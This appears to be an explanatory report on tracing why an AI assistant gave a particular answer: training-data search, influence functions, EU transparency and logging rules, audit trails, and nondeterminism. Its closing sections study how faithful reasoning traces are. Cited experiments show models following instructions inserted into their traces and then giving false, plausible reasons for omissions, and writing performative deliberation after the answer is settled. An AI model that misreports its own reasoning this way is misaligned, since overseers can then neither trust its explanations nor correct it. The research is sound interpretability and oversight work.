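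2. It keeps the most distinctive matches. For each match, it multiplies together how common each token is in the training data, and it keeps the matches with the lowest products. These tend to be long or contain rare words. The number it keeps is 5% of the number of tokens in the answer, so a 458-token answer keeps 23.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each match, choosing at random if there are more.
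4. It merges overlapping matches, and merges excerpts that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents with BM25, using the question and answer together as the query.

The second step reduces clutter, but it may remove the part that matters to the customer. In a long answer, it could easily drop a stock phrase such as "within 30 days" and keep the name of a laptop.

The first step takes the most computation. A 458-token answer contains about 105,000 possible stretches of text, and checking each one against trillions of tokens would take far too long. The system instead uses a suffix array, which is a list of every position in the training data, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. Part of the list might look like this:

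- within 14 days of delivery …
- within 30 days of purchase …
- within 60 days …

If the answer contains "within 30 days of receiving it", that text would belong between the second and third entries. The second entry shares the words "within 30 days of" with it, and the third shares only "within". Because sorting puts the texts with the longest shared beginnings next to each other, the longest match in the training data must be "within 30 days of". The software repeats this search from each token of the answer.

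Each search starts at the middle of the list and discards half of what remains at every step, so it needs only about 40 steps. Doubling the training data would add one more step. The system splits the data into 12 parts and reads from disk twice per step, which comes to 960 disk reads for each token of the answer. Its disks can perform 80,000 reads a second.

For the largest OLMo model at the time, with 32 billion parameters, the system searched 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. In a test on 98 conversations with answers averaging 458 tokens, the first three steps took 4.46 seconds on average. The machine had no graphics processors, but it needed 40 terabytes of fast disk space.

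Liu and colleagues also rated the documents' relevance from 0 (a different topic) to 3 (a direct match with what the user wanted). With the final settings, GPT-4o gave an average of 1.82 to the first document shown and 1.50 to the top five. It rated 63% of the first documents at 2 or higher. For an earlier version, GPT-4o's scores had a correlation of 0.73 with a human expert's. These ratings measure whether a document is on the right topic, so a page about laptop returns that gives a 14-day limit could get a 3.

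Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as a cause of the answer or as evidence for it. The software searches for matches after the answer is complete, so matching documents are not part of the model's context, unlike documents retrieved in a RAG system. A matching document may also be wrong, or use the same words about something else. In one example, a model wrote that Seattle's Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", and the software found documents with those words. For most web documents, users can see the original address and judge the source. Matches can also show that an apparently original phrase or calculation was already in the training data, though not that the model copied it.

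### Finding the documents that changed the model

The direct way to find out whether a document influenced an answer is to remove it, train the model again and compare the two models. Doing this for every document would require billions of training runs. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, write the estimate for a training document *z* and an answer *z′* as

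$$I(z,z')=\nabla_\theta L(\theta^*,z')^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta^*,z),\qquad H=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla^2_\theta L(\theta^*,z_i)$$

Here $\theta^*$ stands for the trained weights and *n* for the number of training documents. The loss *L* measures how badly the model predicts a text, and is lower when the model gives the text a higher probability. The gradient $\nabla_\theta L$ shows how much the loss changes for a small change in each weight. The Hessian, *H*, measures how quickly the gradients change as the weights change. Multiplying by its inverse, $H^{-1}$, accounts for how strongly the rest of the training data constrains each weight. A positive score means that the model would give the answer a lower probability if it had been trained without the document.

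In a hypothetical model with only two weights, the gradient is (2, 1) for the answer "30 days", (2, 0) for document A, and (0, 2) for document B. Without the Hessian, A scores 2 × 2 = 4 and B scores 1 × 2 = 2. If the Hessian is 4 for the first weight, 0.5 for the second, and zero elsewhere, dividing by these values gives A a score of 4 / 4 = 1 and B a score of 2 / 0.5 = 4. Removing A would change little because the other documents keep the first weight close to its current value.

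The computation required grows quickly with the size of the model, because a model with *p* weights has a Hessian with *p*² entries. For 7 billion weights, the software would have to invert a matrix of about 49 quintillion numbers. The computation also grows with the amount of training data, because the formula needs a gradient for every document. The OLMo data would require 3.2 billion gradients, each with as many numbers as the model has weights.

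Researchers therefore compress the gradients and simplify the Hessian. Of the methods Sindlinger and colleagues tested, GradSim leaves out the Hessian, and TrackStar estimates it from how compressed gradients vary together. K-FAC treats each layer separately and approximates that layer's part of the Hessian with two much smaller matrices. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this replaces about 280 trillion numbers with 34 million.

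These shortcuts have made the method feasible for fairly large models. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, Ruis and colleagues used EK-FAC, a refinement of K-FAC, on models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters in 2025. Documents that supported a fact appeared among the 500 highest-scoring ones in only 30% to 55% of cases. The amount of training data is a harder limit than model size, and both groups scored only a sample of it. Sindlinger and colleagues' sample had about 5 million sentences. If the document that taught a model the 30-day limit isn't in the sample, the method can't find it.

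In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) reverse the question by asking how training the model on the answer would affect its predictions of the training documents. They adjust the model to make the answer more likely, and separately to make it less likely, then measure how well each adjusted version predicts each training document. They report better results than earlier methods but call the general task an open problem.

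Influence functions also assume that training continued until the loss reached a minimum, but developers usually stop training language models earlier. They estimate the effect of removing one document at a time, so, like other removal tests, they can miss the influence of redundant documents, such as 10,000 pages that all give a 30-day limit.

### Checking influence scores by retraining

Sindlinger and colleagues tested the scores by training pairs of small models, one on a full collection of text and the other on the same collection with certain sentences removed. For factual knowledge, they removed sentences that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. They also removed sentences that mentioned only one part, unless the name was very common. If only the model trained on the full collection got the fact right, the removed sentences were probably responsible, and a good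 method should rank them highly.

Accuracy fell surprisingly little after the removal, from 20.5% to 17.3% on 3,221 facts with enough support in Wikipedia. The models had to pick the right answer from a list, so they could probably get some facts right from indirect evidence. For many facts, then, there may be no particular document that taught the model the answer.

The researchers then tested only the facts that the full model knew and the reduced model did not, 261 from Wikipedia and 52 from another collection, Common Corpus. At best, 26% of the ten highest-scoring sentences for a Wikipedia fact mentioned both parts of the fact, compared with 35% for Common Corpus. With K-FAC on Wikipedia, two-thirds of the top sentences mentioned only one part, such as Paris without France. The methods did better on some grammatical patterns, with up to 86% for sentences such as "There are few cars".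 Sentences with only one part of a fact may have contributed to the answer, but a customer who wants a source for "30 days" can't use a page that only mentions laptops.

In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught invented facts to a model with 4 billion parameters, so that they would know which documents contained each answer. When the number of documents stating each fact rose from 1 to 50, the share of these documents that EK-FAC found fell from 70% to 45%. For TRAK, another method that uses gradients, it fell from about 90% to below 10%. Adding documents that resembled the question but didn't contain the answer reduced TRAK's share to almost zero. BM25, which only compares words, did well throughout, partly because the invented facts contained distinctive names.

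Part of the problem was the loss. With the standard loss, −ln *p*, the gradient shrinks as the model becomes more confident:

$$\nabla_\theta(-\ln p)=(1-p)\,\nabla_\theta\left(-\ln\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

If the model gives the token "30" in a training page a probability of 0.99, the factor 1 − *p* is 0.01. The token that states the limit then adds very little to the page's score, because the model has learned it so well. Yu and colleagues removed this factor by using the logit of the probability. They also averaged only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. Together, these changes added 35 to 72 percentage points to the share of the right documents found, depending on the method.

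They then tested whether the high-scoring documents mattered to the model by removing them, retraining the model and measuring how far its accuracy on an existing set of facts fell. A larger fall means the method found more influential documents. The change to the loss increased the fall from 8% to 40% for TRAK, and both changes together increased it from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC. This is good evidence that the scores identify influential groups of documents. But removing a group doesn't show which documents in it mattered, and the tests used single-token answers.

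### What closed training data prevents

The developers of most leading assistants don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't search it for matching words, calculate influence scores or repeat the training without certain documents. The developer could run a word search like OLMoTrace, which requires only the full data, but the shop and its customers would have to rely on the developer's account of the results.

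Closed training data also causes problems beyond tracing single answers. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, point out that copyright holders can't check whether developers respected their wishes, and that privacy watchdogs can't assess whether a model was trained on sensitive data.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models, including open ones, to publish a summary of their training content. The rule has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the EU began enforcing it a year later. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older models. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what a summary must contain:

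- the amount of each type of data, in one of three broad ranges, and the latest date of collection
- the names of large public datasets
- the developer's web crawlers, and the domains that make up the top 10% by amount of content collected (small companies can list fewer)
- whether the developer used licensed data, user data or text generated by other models

Developers don't have to list individual works or the exact mix of sources. They also don't have to cover documents that an assistant retrieves while answering, unless the model learns from them. Developers who break the rule can be fined up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

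OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) shows how little detail a summary may contain. It reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text data and names one public dataset, Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. OpenAI gives categories such as "legal and government resources" and "region-specific portals" instead of the domain names requested in the template.

The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker run by researchers in Dublin, grades this summary C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness. Apertus, an open Swiss model, gets A and A+. The tracker has found 80 summaries and lists 46 models that appear to need one but lack it. The lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that most developers who use Common Crawl don't specify which version. Common Crawl publishes new versions regularly,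 so outsiders can't check whether a particular page was in the version used.

### Using a summary to trace one answer

Suppose the shop's limit is 21 days, and an assistant built on GPT-6 Astra answers 30 days without searching. The shop's engineers can't tell from the summary whether the model learned that figure from the shop's old policy, another shop's policy or thousands of similar pages. Even a full list of the top domains might leave out a small shop. If the shop were on the list, the engineers still wouldn't know which pages OpenAI had used, which versions of them, or whether they had affected the answer.

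The dates are more useful. OpenAI says it last collected data for the model on 6 August 2026. If the summary is accurate and the shop introduced the 21-day limit in October, the model can't have learned about the change in training. The summary also names OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, so the engineers can search their server records for its visits. A visit to the old policy page would mean that OpenAI probably collected the page, but wouldn't show that it survived filtering or influenced the answer.

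## Records that let an answer be reconstructed

A shop can't see its model's training data, but it can record most of what else went into an answer. Suppose a customer complains in March that the shop's assistant told them in January they had 14 days to return a laptop, when the policy allowed 30. To reconstruct that answer, the shop's engineers need:

- the model version
- the system prompt and any other instructions
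- the whole conversation
- the search query, search settings and index version, and the text of the passages the search returned
- the tool definitions, and the results of any tool calls
- the temperature and other sampling settings
- the answer itself, and any edits that other software made to it
- the approvals for changes to any of these

Suppose the shop saved all of this except the index version and the text of the passages. The log lists the passages only by ID, starting with "returns-2". The shop rebuilt its index in February, and "returns-2" now contains the 30-day policy. If that passage contained the old 14-day policy in January, the model reported its source correctly, and the engineers should find out why the old page was still in the index. If it already contained the 30-day policy, the model misread it or relied on something else. Asking the question again won't show which happened,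 because the search now uses the new index and we would expect an answer of 30 days in either case.

Saving the text of the passages would show which explanation is right, but the engineers would still need the old index to find out why the search ranked the current policy too low to return it.

### How an audit trail works

An audit trail is a chronological record of events that makes later tampering detectable. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a common format for these records. Each event has an ID, a time, a type, the person or program responsible, and the IDs of the model, dataset and deployment involved. Anything else goes in a free-form field called "details". Because events include the deployment's ID, an auditor can list everything recorded about one deployment in order. The trail also includes human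 decisions, such as approvals and temporary exceptions to the usual rules.

The shop's trail for January might include these events:

| Event | Time | Type | Details |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 January, 15:10 | Evaluation | 98% of returns questions correct with index 56 |
| 101 | 9 January, 09:30 | Approval | Manager approves index 57, citing event 100 |
| 102 | 9 January, 10:00 | Configuration change | Index 57 goes live |
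| 103 | 12 January, 14:03 | Request | Customer's question, index 57, text of passages |
| 104 | 12 January, 14:03 | Response | "You have 14 days", in reply to event 103 |

The engineers can now trace the wrong answer to an index that went live three days earlier. But the proposed format has no standard field for the index version or for linking a response to its request. Unless the shop adds both under "details", its trail can follow the format and still lack the information needed to investigate this complaint.

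To protect the trail against alteration, the software computes a hash for each event. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, and changing even one character of the data gives a different hash. Each event's hash also covers the hash of the event before it:

$$h_i=\text{SHA-256}(e_i,\,h_{i-1})$$

Here $e_i$ is the content of event *i*, and SHA-256 is a standard hash function. If someone changes event 101 from "index 57" to "index 56", its hash no longer matches the one stored with event 102.

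A simple chain still looks valid without its last few events, so replaying it alone can't reveal whether someone has cut the trail short, although Ojewale and colleagues write that it does. Someone who controls the whole file could also change an event and recompute every later hash. The shop can prevent both by regularly sending the latest hash to an outside party, which is close to the external time-stamping the paper suggests for stronger protection.

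Even an intact trail gives only the order of events, and Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that the order doesn't show causation. The assistant might also have answered "14 days" with index 56. To find out, the engineers would have to run the January question with both indexes.

### Model names that don't identify a model

The model name in the log may not identify the version that wrote the answer. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that offer their own models through a programming interface. All nine used dated or numbered names for at least some versions, but only two published a list showing which version each general name currently referred to. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases over 19 months. A business that logged only that name would have to work out the version from the date and DeepSeek's release notes.

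A dated model name is better, but the shop still has to trust the provider that the name is accurate. None of the nine companies gave outsiders a way to check that the model answering a request was the one in its published safety evaluation. Providers can also change their filters or how they route requests without changing the model's name. These findings come from one person's scoring of public documents and interfaces, and a co-author checked the scores against the evidence.

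Providers also withdraw old versions of their models. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service in April 2026, although Amazon's cloud service listed it until September. Once every host has withdrawn a model, nobody outside its developer can use it to reproduce an old answer, however good the records are. A practical solution is to keep old versions available, as the hosting company Replicate does, identifying each one by a hash.

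### Why the same prompt can give a different answer

Even with complete records and the original model, engineers may not be able to reproduce an answer. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so the same context should always give the same answer. But *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, reports a test in which Qwen3-235B, a large open model, was given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens and first differed on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

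The differences come from rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and adding 1,000 gives 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Language models add up long lists of numbers, so the order of the additions can slightly change the probabilities they calculate.

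On a server, that order depends on how many requests the software processes together, because the software splits the sums differently for different batch sizes. The same question can therefore get a different answer when the server is busier. The effect is usually too small to matter unless two tokens are almost equally probable. If the model gives "30" a probability of 0.85 and "14" a probability of 0.12, rounding won't change the choice. But once one token differs, the rest of the answer may change too.

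Setting a random seed makes the random draws repeatable but doesn't affect numerical differences, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) tested thousands of completions from OpenAI's programming interface with fixed seeds and still found rare differences, concentrated at a few token positions. Different hardware can also change the results, and *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) points out that users often can't control which hardware they get.

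Thinking Machines Lab fixed the problem by rewriting three kinds of operation so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the fix increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42.

LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding a similar option to SGLang, a program for running language models. Another method, LLM-42, generates text normally, then checks it and redoes the parts that fail. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), its overhead is roughly proportional to the share of requests that need repeatable answers.

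These remedies are available to whoever runs the model. A company that uses a provider's model should save every answer, because it can't count on generating the same one again. If the provider reveals token probabilities, the company can also feed the saved answer back to the model and measure how probable it was, as *ContextCite* does. Small rounding differences have little effect on that measurement.

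### Tracing a change and justifying it

The shop's audit trail shows that the manager approved index 57 based on a test of index 56. The engineers can trace every step, including who made the decision and on what evidence, but a test of index 56 didn't justify approving index 57.

Azarang sets four conditions for a justified release:

1. The software that goes live is the software that someone tested.
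2. The model version, instructions, tools, retrieval settings and the rest of the configuration are also the ones that someone tested.
3. The test results come from that configuration and not an earlier one.
4. An authorised person approved this release, after seeing the evidence.

The shop's release fails the second and third conditions. Software could have caught this by comparing the index numbers in events 100 and 102, but only because the shop recorded both.

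Azarang's August 2026 study is about agentic software engineering, in which AI agents write most of the code and people decide what to release. It began with a real case in which an automated release process approved a new version using 14 test records, even though the field for identifying what had been tested was blank in every one.

The study then examined the documentation of 47 platforms for releasing software or running AI models. None of them, by default, recorded a hash covering the model version, instructions, tools and retrieval settings together. Of the 27 platforms for AI models and agents, 16 kept fixed version numbers for all or most of this configuration. Version numbers are weaker than a hash because the material they refer to can change. In Google's Vertex AI, for example, a numbered version may store a file's address instead of its contents. Eight of the 27 AI platforms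 recorded by default who approved a release and when, compared with 13 of the 20 conventional release platforms.

Azarang also checked 30 public software projects, including 15 that used tools to sign a statement of how each released file was built. Only seven of those 15 had releases that allowed a check, and five of the seven had a complete link between file and statement. Most of the others published only source code on the page examined, so there was no built file to check. This part of the study covered ordinary software files, not the instructions or retrieval settings of an AI system.

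The study has a single author, who used AI models for the grading. Documentation may also not match what a platform records. The main finding depends on how strict the grading is. The first round credited four platforms with recording the full hash by default. A second round, done without access to the first, credited none, and Azarang settled all four disagreements in favor of the stricter reading.

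### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and major unplanned changes, and monitor the system once it is in use. The article sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. These include the time of each use and the people who verified the result. The appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* points out that the Act doesn't specify which data other systems must record. The Act doesn't mention prompts, retrieved passages or index versions.

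The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. It left the wording of Article 12 alone but postponed the date from which it applies:

| High-risk systems | Article 12 applies from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by the EU product laws listed in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

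According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data-protection law, provides otherwise. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a draft company compliance guide, gives the same minimum for organisations that use such systems.

An assistant that only answers questions about returns and deliveries is unlikely to count as high-risk, so Article 12 probably does not require the shop to keep any of the records in this example. A bank's assistant that assesses whether customers can afford a loan is more likely to count as high-risk.

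The amendment also lets the EU's AI Office order a company to provide access to a system, explain it and retain relevant data, whether or not the system is high-risk. With some exceptions, these powers cover assistants built by the same company as their underlying general-purpose model, and AI systems in the largest online platforms and search engines. A shop that builds its own assistant on another company's model would not normally fall into either group.

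### Privacy, trade secrets and access

The records that explain an answer best are also the most sensitive. Customers may type their address or mention an illness, and a tool may return their order history. Ojewale and colleagues suggest putting only hashes and redacted summaries in the main trail, with pointers to fuller logs that fewer people can open. The shop can then delete a customer's conversation from the fuller log without breaking the chain of hashes. However, the remaining hash can only confirm that a saved copy is genuine, so if nobody has a copy, the shop can no longer reconstruct the answer.

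The shop could also remove personal details before they reach the model. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, and one of them, at a government digital service, follows this rule. The shop can then save the exact context without saving the customer's name. If it instead removes the details only from the log, its engineers no longer have the text that the model received.

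Trade secrets cause a similar conflict between companies. A model provider may not want to show a shop its filters, and the shop may not want an outside auditor to read its internal documents. Ojewale and colleagues propose that each company publish a signed reference to a record, containing the record's hash and a few harmless details such as the model version. An auditor can verify that the record exists and hasn't changed, but would still have to read "returns-2" to find out whether it said 14 or 30 days.

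The table shows what each party can typically see when a shop rents its model.

| Information | Shop | Outside auditor | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | If logged | If the shop allows it | Yes |
| Retrieved passages and index version | If logged | If the shop allows it | Only cited links or quotations |
| Model version | The name the provider gives | The same name, if the shop shares it | Usually not |
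| Provider's filters and routing | No | No | No |
| Tests and approvals | If logged | If the shop allows it | No |

Abraham and Bucknall found that none of the seven model developers with both a chatbot and a programming interface disclosed which dated version of its model the chatbot was using.

An answer can also lose its link to the record when someone copies it elsewhere. An engineering lead at a bank told Bosch and colleagues that missing traceability was a "significant issue" there, because staff copied AI-generated text into their work without recording where it came from. Even if the bank had a perfect log of the original answer, a colleague who later found the text in a report would have no ID to look it up with.

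## The model's own explanations and reasoning traces

When the shop's records don't settle why a customer got a wrong answer, an engineer can ask the assistant. Suppose it told a customer they had 14 days to return a laptop, and the engineer types "Why 14 days?" The model will almost certainly reply with a fluent reason. It may also have written several pages of reasoning before it gave the customer the limit. Either text could accurately describe how the model reached its answer, but the evidence for that has to come from tests.

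### Explanations, traces and summaries

A self-explanation that comes after the answer can't have caused it, so at best it describes the cause correctly. Most citation markers have the same limitation.

A model writes its reasoning trace before its answer. For the laptop question, the trace might begin "There are two policies, and the second one is newer". The trace is in the context when the model writes the answer, so it can change the answer, though it may not. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes traces that take part in the model's computation from traces that mainly rationalise a result. Training doesn't necessarily favour the first kind. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) reports that prominent published training recipes mainly reward a correct final answer, whatever the trace contains.

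Companies that rent a model usually get only a summary of the trace. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page of developer documentation, says no setting returns the raw trace and a different model writes the summary. Anthropic's newest models leave out even the summary unless the developer asks for it. OpenAI also withholds the raw trace and provides a summary on request. OpenAI's sample response to a question about the capital of France includes a summary that mentions possibly adding a hint of the city's charm, but the answer is just "The capital of France is Paris." A reader can't tell whether that idea affected the answer, or how much of the trace the summary left out. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models do provide the raw trace, as the company's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* describes.

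When the engineer asks the follow-up question, the model may also be unable to read its earlier reasoning. By default, OpenAI models released before GPT-5.6 drop the trace from the context when the user sends the next message, so such a model would have to explain "14 days" without it.

### Why a trace can influence an answer and still be incomplete

Suppose the trace reads "The current policy gives 30 days, so the limit is 30 days." If an engineer changes both numbers to 45 and the model then answers "45 days", the trace clearly influences the answer. But the trace may still omit other influences, such as an instruction in the system prompt to prefer longer limits, or weights that made 30 a likely answer before the reasoning began. The network does billions of calculations for each token, and only the token appears in the trace.

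*Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (2026) describes three conditions that Barez and colleagues proposed in 2025 for a faithful trace: the steps must be sound, affect the answer, and leave out nothing important. The laptop trace meets the second condition but not the third.

Some omissions from a reasoning trace are harmless. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. Anyone who knows that fact can still follow the trace. Omitting an instruction to prefer longer limits is more serious, because a reader couldn't guess it.

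A trace can also help a model without being a correct derivation. Puduppully and colleagues trained small models on artificial arithmetic problems whose traces software can check step by step. Every training trace was valid. On the hardest test problems, which were longer than any in training, 31.6% of the correct answers came with an invalid trace. More than half of those traces had correct arithmetic but used the wrong quantities somewhere. An assistant asked about the laptop policy would make the same mistake if it took "30 days" from the phone policy and the laptop policy happened to give the same number.

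In another experiment, the researchers trained models on traces that belonged to different problems. These models still answered 82% of problems of familiar length correctly, mostly the short ones, without ever writing a valid trace. The models had only 124 million parameters, and the study did not measure whether traces reflected the models' internal computation. But it shows that a correct answer is weak evidence that the reasoning before it is valid.

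### Adding a hint

In a hint test, researchers ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint in the prompt, such as "An expert thinks the answer is B." If the answer changes to B, the hint probably caused the change, and a faithful trace or explanation should mention the hint. Turpin and colleagues used this method in 2023 and found that models often followed a hint without mentioning it. Chen and colleagues got a similar result with reasoning models in 2025.

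Those results showed that a fluent explanation can omit the decisive cause, but they are a poor guide to current models. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) note that stronger models follow misleading hints less often, which leaves fewer cases to examine. They quote Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, in which the company reported having no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

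A newer version of the test puts the hint in the trace instead of the prompt. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (March 2026) asked three open models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They chose 50 questions for which one item, Einstein in this example, appeared in more than 99% of answers. They then inserted a sentence at the start of the trace telling the model to leave that item out, and let the model continue as if it had written the sentence itself.

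Some insertions gave an extreme reason, such as hatred of humans, and others a plausible one, such as that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name. The researchers then asked the model why the item was missing and had an LLM judge check whether it mentioned the inserted reason as its own.

| | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected item included, no insertion | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
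| Expected item included, extreme reason | 26.4% | 8.1% | 7.8% |
| Expected item included, plausible reason | 43.6% | 7.1% | 13.9% |
| Extreme reason disclosed | 5.1% | 17.9% | 1.0% |
| Plausible reason disclosed | 35.3% | 70.9% | 14.2% |

Inserting extreme reasons into the trace cut the rate of expected items by 73 to 92 percentage points. Hao and colleagues give the same range for plausible reasons, but their figures for those show drops of 56 to 93 points. In both cases, the results show that the text of a trace can strongly affect an answer.

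The disclosure rates are harder to interpret because the follow-up question appears to have come after every answer, including those that still contained the expected item. DeepSeek-R1 kept the item in 43.6% of its answers after a plausible reason, so those answers had no omission to explain. If all its disclosures came from the other 56.4%, its rate among answers that changed would be about 63%, not 35%. The same correction raises its rate for extreme reasons only to about 7%.

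Hao and colleagues describe the silence as concealment. The gap between the two kinds of reason suggests a narrower explanation. Developers train models not to express hatred of humans, and this training may also stop them from repeating such a statement. The effect for the engineer is the same either way. In the Einstein example, the model said it had left him out because he overshadows other scientists, a believable reason that had nothing to do with the omission.

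### Finding the steps that matter

Researchers can also edit or delete parts of a model's own trace. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an early study in which researchers cut Claude models' traces short and added mistakes to them. The models' answers depended on the traces much more in some tasks than in others.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, tested nine open models on seven sets of reasoning problems. At each step of a trace, they used the model's internal values to estimate whether it had settled on the correct answer, and compared this estimate with whether the model had stated that answer in the trace yet. The two agreed at 61.9% of steps. In 58.0% of the mismatches they detected, the estimate had stopped changing but the model went on writing what looked like deliberation. Replacing the text of such steps had almost no effect on accuracy.

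Agreement varied greatly with the type of problem. It was 91% for one model on a set of logic problems and 4% for another on a set of planning problems. The method tracks only the probability of the correct answer, so it can miss other effects a step has. But it gives a good reason not to assume that the model decided at the last "therefore" in a trace.

Can a reader at least tell which steps mattered? Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, published in September, measured the importance of a step by stopping the model just before it and letting the model finish the problem 50 times. They did the same from just after the step. The step's importance, which they call its advantage, is

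$$A=Q-V$$

where *V* is the share of continuations from before the step that reach the original answer, and *Q* is the share from after it. In one trace for a geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error. The first of these steps changed nothing. The second, in which the model found a wrong sign in the position of a point, raised the share from about 52% to 94%. The two sentences look equally important on the page.

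Du and colleagues called a step consequential if it changed the share by more than 10 percentage points. In their main test, which used a small Qwen model on mathematics problems, only 1.8% of steps qualified. They then asked other language models to identify these steps from the text. Estimates from 50 continuations are noisy, so even a perfect judge could not get a perfect score. The best judge without special training scored about one-ninth of the maximum they calculated to be possible given that noise.

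Training helped the judges find consequential steps, but mainly when the final answer was wrong. Among the 0.5% of steps that each trained judge ranked highest, 55% to 60% were consequential when the answer was wrong, close to the highest share possible. When the answer was right, only 8% to 16% were consequential, out of a possible 72%. Wrong answers may be easier to judge partly because the model often invents them in its last step, which is a simple pattern to learn.

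If the model would write "the newer policy applies" in nearly every continuation, that step has an advantage near zero even though the answer may depend on it. Du and colleagues accept this limitation and treat advantage as a measure of what a step adds, not of whether it is logically necessary.

They also applied the measure to a hint test. A small Qwen model judged 100 personal conflicts in which most readers thought the writer was in the wrong. A hint that the writer was not in the wrong raised the model's agreement with that view from 37% to 95%. It also reduced the share of traces with at least one consequential step from 58% to 15%. So a trace can mention the hint, and so pass the usual test, even when the prompt has already determined the answer and no step of the trace has much effect on it.

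### Predicting answers to changed questions

An explanation may still be useful if it helps people predict what the assistant will do next, a property called simulatability. To measure it, researchers show an observer a question and the model's answer, then ask the observer to predict the model's answer to a slightly different question. The observer predicts once without the model's explanation and once with it.

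Mayne and colleagues, whose study appeared in February 2026, turned this into a score called Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG):

$$\text{NSG}=\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}}-\text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1-\text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

Here Acc is the share of correct predictions, with and without the explanation. Suppose the shop's assistant tells a customer that they can return an unopened laptop after 20 days, and explains that the limit is 30 days from delivery. An observer then predicts the assistant's answers to 20 changed questions, in which 35 days have passed, for example, or the box is open. Without the explanation the observer gets 12 right, and with it 15:

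$$\text{NSG}=\frac{0.75-0.60}{1-0.60}=0.375$$

The explanation removed three of the observer's eight errors. A score of 1 means it removed all of them, 0 means it made no difference, and a negative score means it misled the observer. The score is unstable when prediction is already easy. If the observer improved from 18 correct answers to 19, that single question would produce an NSG of 0.5.

The study covered 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, and 7,000 pairs of questions. Each model made yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a patient has heart disease or whether an employee will leave. The changed questions came from real records that differed from the original in at most two features. Five language models, most of them among the 18, served as observers.

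Explanations from every model raised the observers' accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which gives an NSG of 11.0% to 36.5%. The results also held when the observers read reasoning traces instead.

Between about 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning they led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Across all the models, NSG averaged 6.0% on such moral dilemmas and 42.8% on diagnosing diabetes.

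Mayne and colleagues also tested whether models have special knowledge of their own decisions. They replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations had a higher NSG in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 points. This is evidence of limited self-knowledge. For GPT-5 models, the NSG was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with the substitutes, so the substitutes provided almost nine-tenths of the benefit.

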